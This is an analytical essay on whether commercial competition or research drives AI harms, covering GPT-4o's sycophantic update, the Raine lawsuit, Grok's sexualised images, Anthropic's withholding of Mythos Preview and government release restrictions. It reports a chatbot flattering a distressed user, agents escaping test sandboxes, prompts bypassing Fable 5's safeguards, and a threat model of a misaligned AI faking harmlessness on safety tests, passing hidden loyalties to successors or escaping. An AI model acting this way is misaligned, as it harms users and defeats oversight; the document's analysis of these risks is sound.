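Two weeks after the Financial Times report, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was too eager to please, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. In one of the examples in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

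OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked good separately. One of them rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The update then did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had been discussing the risk for some time and was researching users' emotional reliance on chatbots. The company went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

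Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same results. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to investigate the testers' concerns or to finish turning its research into a test. Georgetown Law concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, and lists the cuts to testing earlier that month among the events leading up to it. But OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a rival in its account, and the tests in the Financial Times report were mainly about serious misuse, so shortening them can't explain why the company failed to catch the update's flattery.

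Competition for customers may make a model less safe during training, before the company decides when to release it. A company that wants people to keep using its product has good reason to train the model on what they like, and because people like praise, the model may learn to flatter them. If the company then asks a sample of users whether they prefer the new version, they are likely to say yes, which makes the flattery look like an improvement. A longer delay before release would not correct this, because the company would still need a measure of success other than user preference.

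### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case, which concerns GPT-4o, would test whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race.

The family's *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, knowingly brought forward the launch of GPT-4o while bypassing safety procedures, and that investors pressed for this. It also alleges that ChatGPT had been instructed to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that five days before the launch OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI allegedly loosened the rules again in February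 2025.

The family's claims remain unproven. Dataconomy's *The OpenAI lawsuit over a teens death just took a darker turn* (2025) reported that, after the amended complaint, OpenAI said teenagers' wellbeing was a top priority and pointed to safeguards such as directing users to crisis hotlines and moving sensitive conversations to a newer model. Other families have since made similar accusations. Tech Justice Law describes one suit, over another user's death, that became part of a joint proceeding in February 2026. In June, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeated the claim that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. The one-week detail matches what OpenAI told The Washington Post, but the Post's report doesn't say that Altman overruled anyone.

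Even if a court accepts everything the Raines allege, the launch date is the part of OpenAI's conduct with the weakest connection to Adam's death. The tests that OpenAI compressed were for weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, not for what happens when a distressed teenager talks to a chatbot for months. Adam began using ChatGPT four months after the launch and died seven months after that, so OpenAI had almost a year to correct the product. In the complaint, the family blames "deliberate design choices" that they say OpenAI made to keep users engaged. If they are right, competition for customers contributed to the harm, but more weeks of testing would have prevented it only if someone had tested long conversations with vulnerable people and OpenAI had acted on the results.

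### Late reports at Google and xAI, and Grok's images

Companies in a hurry can also publish their safety findings late. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April, each before publishing a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of tests and known limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

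When a report is late, customers and outside researchers can't check the company's tests until people are already using the model, even if the company ran them. Delaying the release by a few weeks would have fixed this completely, with much less work than more testing, since the company only had to finish writing the report. None of these late reports is tied to a known injury, so the harm was to public oversight.

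Grok caused direct harm in late December 2025 and early January 2026, when users of the social network X asked it to undress people in photographs and it produced sexualised images of real women and some children. After a public outcry and pressure from several governments, xAI limited the feature to paying customers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

A shortage of time probably doesn't explain this. Anyone who spent an afternoon testing the feature for misuse could have found the problem, and xAI introduced restrictions within weeks of coming under pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses intimate images made without consent as its example of a market failure, because the victims suffer harm that the company does not. In the testing calculation, this means that *s*, the company's share of the harm, was close to zero. A company that bears only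 a twentieth of the harm in that example doesn't test at all, even without a rival. Competition may still have played a part, because xAI promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, which made loose safeguards part of what it was selling.

### What departing employees have said

Several people have left OpenAI saying that it puts products first. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, later said that shipping dates had made safety work "rushed and not very solid". Jan Leike resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". More than two years later, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it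 slows down when it needs to.

People who resign in protest are not representative of the staff, and employees who think the company is careful have less reason to speak publicly. Still, these three worked on safety or saw it up close, and they made similar complaints at different times.

Their complaints are only partly about time. Leike had co-led a team that studied how to control AI systems far more advanced than GPT-4o. OpenAI broke up the team after both leaders resigned, and Georgetown Law cites reports that nearly half of the company's researchers on such long-term risks left in the following months. A later launch date for GPT-4o would not have protected that research. Competition can take people and computing power away from safety work years before there is a product to test, and counting testing days would miss that loss.

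### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts that commercial competition can lower companies' safety standards, but he thinks it can also raise them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is workable and market pressure then leads its rivals to adopt it. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

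His main example is hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has seen something similar with customers and the press. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods for others to copy.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) supports part of this with economic theory. It analyzes a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's costs rise and its competitors gain. Competition therefore generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too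 little, because it receives only part of the benefit of making the model safer.

The result depends on who pays for accidents. In Tsoy's basic model, the agencies pay for all their own accidents, whereas Grok's victims were strangers to xAI. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition probably rewards safety when a fault annoys or embarrasses a paying customer, but it protects everyone else much less.

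The hiring example has a similar limit, since candidates can reward only what they know about. OpenAI's protections were strongest in the products it sold and weakest in its internal tests, as one would expect if companies compete on the safety that outsiders can see. The evidence for the race to the top also comes mostly from Amodei. He also admits that a company does most to improve others' safety practices when it is in the lead, but that staying there requires it to keep advancing the technology, which speeds up everyone.

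### Karpf's answer

Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the leader of such a company should have much say over the pace. His Tech Policy Press article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies to Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and believes his concern is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects good intentions to give way when they conflict with that much money. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them as soon as they became inconvenient. Some companies' safety policies already allow them to relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without it.

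Karpf's best argument concerns outside evaluators. Amodei had offered to give them desks and employee-like access inside Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors do, he argues, the evaluators are not independent. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

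Karpf also says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, which was a fair reading of parts of the September plan but is less accurate now. In November Amodei proposed legislation covering testing, auditing and the pace of development, and Anthropic postponed its next training run at a real commercial cost. But Anthropic chose the length of that delay and can end it, which is what Karpf objects to.

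Karpf would rather have regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. In the testing calculation, this would raise *s*. An increase from a fifth to the whole would add more than six weeks of testing, even if no rival slowed down. Liability would work best against harms like Grok's images, where the victims are identifiable and the company can afford to pay them. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

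## Whether research can be separated from commercial release

Stricter liability would give AI companies a reason to release models more carefully, but they would still have to release them, because sales and the prospect of sales pay for research. People who blame unsafe AI on commercial release rather than research assume that research could continue at its present speed without commercial release. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, to which its founders pledged $1 billion in 2015. By 2019 it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, so it created a for-profit arm in which investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*.

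### How sales pay for research

In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing to train and run its models and had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors covered the shortfall because they expected customers to pay later. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached $16.96 billion and almost covered its operating costs, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

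OpenAI depends more heavily on investors. It spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned in the same quarter, based on figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than half of its 2025 spending went to research and development, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
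|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Total spending, 2025 | $12.65 billion | $34 billion |
| Main technical cost, 2025 | $7.33 billion (computing to train and run models) | $19 billion (research and development) |
| Large fundraising in 2026 | $107.3 billion (November) | $122 billion (March) |
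| Stock listing | 19 November 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

Anthropic's computing figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't compare directly with OpenAI's research figure.

Sales also persuade investors to invest more. Anthropic's run rate, the revenue it would earn in a year if current sales continued, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches*. By November 2026 it was $81 billion, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). That month the company's stock listing raised $81.3 billion, and six companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. All six make chips or rent out computing power, so they gain when Anthropic trains and serves more models.

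### What companies learn from users

Users give developers information as well as money. OpenAI trained the flattering version of GPT-4o partly on users' ratings. Failures after release also help developers by exposing faults that tests missed. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain the model.

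In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and engineers corrected the failures. He couldn't see why very powerful AI would be different.

For now, this link between release and research is probably weaker than the financial one. A company whose staff and agents use its best model all day can learn many of the same things without releasing it to customers, although its engineers are unlikely to use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager or a fraudster would.

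The link between research and release would be much stronger if models kept learning on the job, as Sutskever expects. He imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a very able 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, and learns to be a programmer or a doctor after deployment. Patel pointed out that copies in different jobs could pool what they learned, so a single model might come to do every job in the economy without redesigning itself. Releasing such a model would make it more capable, so a rule that delayed its release would also slow capability research.

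### What rivals learn from a launch

A launch shows rivals what AI can do and what customers will pay for. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI struggled to win customers for agents that write software, while Anthropic's Claude Code did well. OpenAI already had a competing product, Codex, but its president, Greg Brockman, recalled that it attracted little attention (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). Brockman said the company improved Codex without letting the competition distract it. Even so, OpenAI was working harder in a market where a rival had just demonstrated the level of demand.

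Launches that come close together are weaker evidence of imitation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so both projects must have been well under way. One company may have hurried its launch because of the other, but it can't have built its model in response to the other's launch.

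Rivals can also copy a released model by distillation. In an October reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei wrote that distillation was generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic, but that it worried him for national security reasons. Distillation mainly helps companies that are behind, so it speeds up frontier progress only if the leader works faster because others are catching up.

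### The pressure to sell a finished model

A company that has paid to train a model needs to recover the cost, and it has usually already ordered computing power for later models. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year, which is about equal to a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

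Anthropic can leave some of these contracts, such as a lease with SpaceX that it may end on 90 days' notice from 2027. Under others, it must pay whether or not it uses the computing power, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) explain in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. A company that orders computing power for research years ahead therefore also needs customers when the payments come due.

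A company with these bills can still delay a model's launch, however. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November fundraising added roughly $105 billion, excluding the portion that went to existing shareholders. Even without sales, this money would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic can afford to hold back a model for several months, but it can't pay for a decade of computing without customers. OpenAI has less room because its losses are much larger.

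A company may find it harder to give up a lead over its rivals. If it is six months ahead and holds its model back for four, it has only two months to sell a model that no rival can match. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by withholding Mythos-class models from general release. Large customers can also leave. Five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the quality of OpenAI's Astra.

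A company can also use its lead by giving its model to its own researchers, without selling it. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company plans for AI to take over the building of AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If so, commercial competition puts pressure on research even when the company isn't rushing to launch anything.

Some observers expect the stock listing to increase the pressure. David Hsu of the Wharton business school said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, CBS News). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace both training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (*Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Hindustan Times).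 Anthropic postponed its next training run later that month.

Anthropic's ownership rules make the promise more credible. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. But the companies that supply its computing power can exert pressure through their contracts, and Amodei can ignore a falling share price for much longer than he can delay paying them.

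### Claude in 2022

Anthropic tried to separate building from release before it had any of these obligations. In the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees, it finished training the first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided to keep testing it internally because he feared releasing it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway.

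Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected holding back Claude in 2022 was the right choice, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It may have delayed the AI race by about three months, if a launch by a little-known startup would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT's did. Any delay was short because Anthropic controlled only its own model.

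ChatGPT's launch is good evidence that releases matter. Anthropic had already had a similar chatbot, Claude, for months without setting off a rush of investment. The rush came once the public could use ChatGPT. Much of that money went into building stronger models, so the launch probably sped up capability research more than Claude's private existence had.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is also evidence that one company can't keep research separate from commercial release for long. Anthropic kept building models while it held Claude back. By March 2024 it was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public, and it had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Amodei argued that identifying the dangers required building and studying powerful systems. Anthropic could not have continued that work at the frontier with the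 resources of a 50-person startup.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever made a more deliberate attempt to separate research from commercial release in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product", as Singh notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*.

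By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure. When Patel asked whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still saw a benefit in avoiding what he called the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said he might change the plan because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because the world would benefit from having the best AI in use.

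Sutskever had also come to think it more important to release AI gradually and early. He argued that people find it hard to imagine AI much stronger than today's, and that reading an essay about it doesn't affect them the way seeing it work does. He predicted that companies would become far more cautious, and governments more willing to act, once AI was visibly powerful. Even if his company did go straight to superintelligence, he said, he would release it in stages. These reasons aren't commercial, so even a laboratory with no interest in sales and no pressure from investors could decide that it ought to release its models.

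Sutskever said the company would work out how to make money later. He argued that it could do serious research on the $3 billion it had raised by then, because its rivals spend much of their larger budgets on serving customers, selling products and building features. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was already spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. By those estimates, OpenAI spent more on research in a year than Sutskever's company had raised in total, even though products took up part of OpenAI's budget.

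Two years after its founding, the company had no product and had given no public demonstration, yet it was valued at about $32 billion, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). In July 2026, after a rare look at the company's secret research, Nvidia announced an investment and access to its newest computing platform, which should increase the company's training capacity tenfold. The company used private access to its research to persuade an investor that more computing would be worth the money, as other companies use a successful product.

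In October Singh put the company's total funding at $8 billion. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year would use that up in about six weeks. Over two years, 29 new, smaller research laboratories raised $23 billion between them, though fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Investors will therefore fund research without products, at least for a while, but the 29 laboratories' total was only slightly more than OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

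The company still faces some commercial pressure. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and said one investor expected a first model within about a week. Much of that article rests on rumour, and Singh, writing two months later, mentions no such launch. Competition also affects the company's research. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas for making AI learn as efficiently as people do, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

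Safe Superintelligence has done research for more than two years without a commercial release. It hasn't shown that a company can do this at the frontier, because nobody outside the company and its backers knows how good its models are.

### Racing without customers

Some people would want to build AI even if nobody could make money from it. OpenAI's founders wanted to in 2015, before they had anything to sell, and Sutskever later left a company with hundreds of millions of users to start a new one. Researchers want to solve the problem, and many want to be first. When OpenAI launched Astra, Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on it as the moment when someone created artificial general intelligence (AGI). That was partly a sales pitch, but a claim to be first appeals to scientists as well as customers.

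States have a non-commercial motive for building powerful AI. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This is a reason to build quickly even if no customer uses the result. A government that wanted AI for defence or intelligence might prefer that nobody else had it.

Companies have an interest in making this argument because it justifies what they already want to do. But commercial interests sometimes conflict with the demands of state rivalry. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic has given up significant business by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries. Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, against the wishes of industry partners it depends on. Its motives are hard to separate, since those limits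 may also protect it from Chinese competitors, but the refusal to sell costs it revenue.

Without commerce, AI would probably advance more slowly. Prestige isn't enough to attract $895 billion for computing, and the nonprofit version of OpenAI ran short of money at a tiny fraction of that sum. A large state could pay if it thought its survival was at stake, as the United States paid for the first atomic bombs. A race between states would bring fewer product launches but more secrecy, and would probably widen the gap between the best models and those the public can use.

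### Root causes and places to intervene

A root cause of a harm is something without which the harm would not have happened. A place to intervene is somewhere people can act to prevent the harm, and it can be very different from the root cause. For example, seat belts save lives, although a missing seat belt doesn't cause a crash.

Research is a root cause of every harm that AI does, but only in the sense that nobody can misuse a model that doesn't exist. Companies now build models as fast as they do largely because of commercial pressure, since they could not spend on this scale without customers or the expectation of them. People who blame commercial pressure are therefore right about its importance, but wrong to treat research as the harmless alternative. If money from sales pays for faster research, commercial pressure may also contribute to accidents inside laboratories, including those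 with models that no company plans to sell.

Slowing releases would not necessarily slow research much. If a law made every company wait six months before selling a new model, companies would lose some revenue at first, then launch models as often as before, each six months older than it would otherwise have been. Research would slow if customers paid less for older models or investors lost patience, but this might take years. The gap between internal and public models would grow by six months' worth of progress. The law would give defenders time to prepare for misuse by customers, but would do little about theft of models or accidents in testing.

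Slowing research affects releases much sooner than slowing releases affects research. Once companies have launched the models they already have, they have nothing stronger to sell. They could still find new uses for old models, and state programmes might continue if the limit on research covered only companies.

Someone could accept all this and still choose to limit releases first. Outsiders can see a launch, a developer can usually reverse it, and companies already hold models back for months at a time. Training happens out of sight, and limiting it would mean asking companies to leave some of the computing power they have promised to pay for idle.

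## Building a model and holding it back

AI companies have been holding back finished models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version instead. It also wrote that nobody could control such research without slowing AI as a whole, and it restricted only the release.

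In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions at intervals, so that people could study each one before the next came out, and meanwhile share the two largest with partners in AI and security. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the experiment, Solaiman et al. (2019) wrote that the pauses allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI released the full version in November.

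OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 during the delay. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain it to write propaganda for four different ideologies. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full version.

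Staged release did much less to keep others from obtaining the technology. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated it that month. OpenAI noted in its six-month review that some groups had also held back their largest models, so its example had some influence. But by November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI finished the staged release mainly to give the field a complete test case.

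OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by then, probably because GPT-2 wasn't reliable enough to be much use to spammers. Staged release could also explain this, but that is less likely because the second-largest version was nearly as convincing as the full one and had been public since August.

### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI later favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing models in frequent small steps so that developers and society can learn from each. Unlike staged release, which divides one generation of models into steps, it treats each new generation as a step. Supporters argue that users find faults that laboratory tests miss, and that schools, employers and governments adapt more easily to several small changes than to one large one. Mistakes are also easier to reverse than they were in 2019. OpenAI could never have recalled GPT-2's weights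 after publishing them, but it can restore an older version of ChatGPT in a day, as it did after an April 2025 update made the model flatter users.

How much AI changes with each release depends on the speed of research as well as on the release schedule. If a company launches a model every six months and its research doubles in speed, each launch brings twice as large a change, although the schedule looks just as gradual. Learning from releases also depends on the harm being survivable. The harm from a flattering chatbot was bearable overall, though some users were hurt, and OpenAI learned something from it, but nobody would want to learn about biological weapons in the same way.

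### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe low, and thought the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release, though it was very uncertain about this. Its main worry was hacking. The model had found flaws that developers didn't know about in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without human guidance. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had survived for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

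The partners in Project Glasswing agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Defenders would fix important programs before attackers had a comparable model, while Anthropic developed safeguards for a general release and tried them first on a weaker model. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

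Anthropic used the delay to work on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and in the month before the model's June launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them. An earlier release would have had weaker protection, and a longer delay would have meant giving up more revenue.

The model was not as well contained as Anthropic intended. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the outsiders who reached it through a contractor's account, a group of hobbyists, did so on 7 April, the day of the announcement. They had access before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which helps to protect American hospitals and power grids. Fortune reported that they were still using the model more than two weeks later. They caused no known damage.

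### What defenders did with the time

Companies that could repair their own code gained the most. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

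Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had a harder time. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 62% were real and serious. If the same rate held for the rest, close to 3,900 would be real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write fixes.

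The backlog grew over the following months. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 possible flaws, but the ledger marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Over 1,600 were duplicates of flaws already reported. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had also begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them. The maintainer of curl, which many other programs use to transfer data, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

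These numbers, which Garrity calls damning, leave out much of the repair work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can count only the open-source flaws, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without appearing in the ledger. Garrity found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. He found that attackers had exploited only two of them, and he takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be because the flaws were of little use to attackers or because defenders repaired the useful ones first, and the count doesn't show which.

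The delay therefore gave well-staffed companies an advantage but left volunteers with a long list of work. More months would have helped the volunteers only if they had also gotten more people or better tools. Meanwhile, Anthropic's customers had used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Most of these customers were fixing their own code, which is easier, and some of the flaws may have been minor. Even so, defenders seem to benefit from wide access to a good model as well as from early access to the best one.

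### The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, but the US government's export controls of 12 June 2026 took its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

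Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models, and all those it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those tests were sound, the order kept almost nothing from foreign attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account is not neutral. But it said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tried the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

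Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and to report serious failures of their safeguards quickly. It also began drafting a scale with other companies to rate how severe these failures are. The rating would depend on how much the technique helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes and how easily other people could discover it.

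Most of this was useful, though it probably didn't require taking the model away from everybody. Anthropic warned at the time that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. No developer knows how to make a model whose safeguards nobody can bypass.

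The order also affected research, perhaps by accident. It covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It therefore limited internal use as well as sales, but it did not stop the company from training the next model.

The government acted earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government a new model up to 30 days before wider release, according to Fortune (2026), but the scheme was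 not ready.

OpenAI complied on 26 June but objected. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official denied it, saying that companies alone decide when to release a model.

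The restriction lasted 13 days, and Axios did not report that the extra testing had found any flaws. The more serious danger was inside OpenAI, where agents in hacking tests were already breaking out of their sandboxes while officials considered who could safely buy GPT-5.6 Sol. Limiting customers could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face that followed, because no customer took part in it.

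### The argument against delaying release alone

These three delays led to the most direct criticism of the practice, *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in late June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It argues that companies and governments shouldn't delay a release unless they also slow the development and internal use of AI. The author calls this recommendation tentative and is mainly concerned about a misaligned AI taking over or a few people using AI to seize power.

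A model that does AI research inside a company can pass on bad aims, or a secret loyalty to a few people, to its successor. The company therefore makes its most important decision when it lets the first model take over the research. A safety check at release comes after that decision, though it seems sensible because the harm may appear only once the successor is released.

A company could in theory inspect the successor, find the fault and never release it. The essay gives several reasons to doubt this. A system capable of taking over might be able to pass its safety tests by pretending to be harmless, or to outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to stop it. Rivals and governments would want to use it because it was so capable. It might also escape, or someone might steal it. These are all predictions about systems much stronger than any that exist, and the argument is much weaker if AI can't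 take over AI research in the near future.

Even with present models, delaying release widens the gap between what a company has internally and what the public can use. People outside the company then have less time to understand a new ability before a stronger one arrives, and safety researchers at universities have to study older models. Only the company, its partners and the officials it deals with can use the most advanced models. In June, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) relayed reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The article did not name the model they used, but the case shows that a state may get help with hacking that a company refuses to sell to the public. Some people will find this reassuring, while others will see it as a good reason to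 worry about withheld models.

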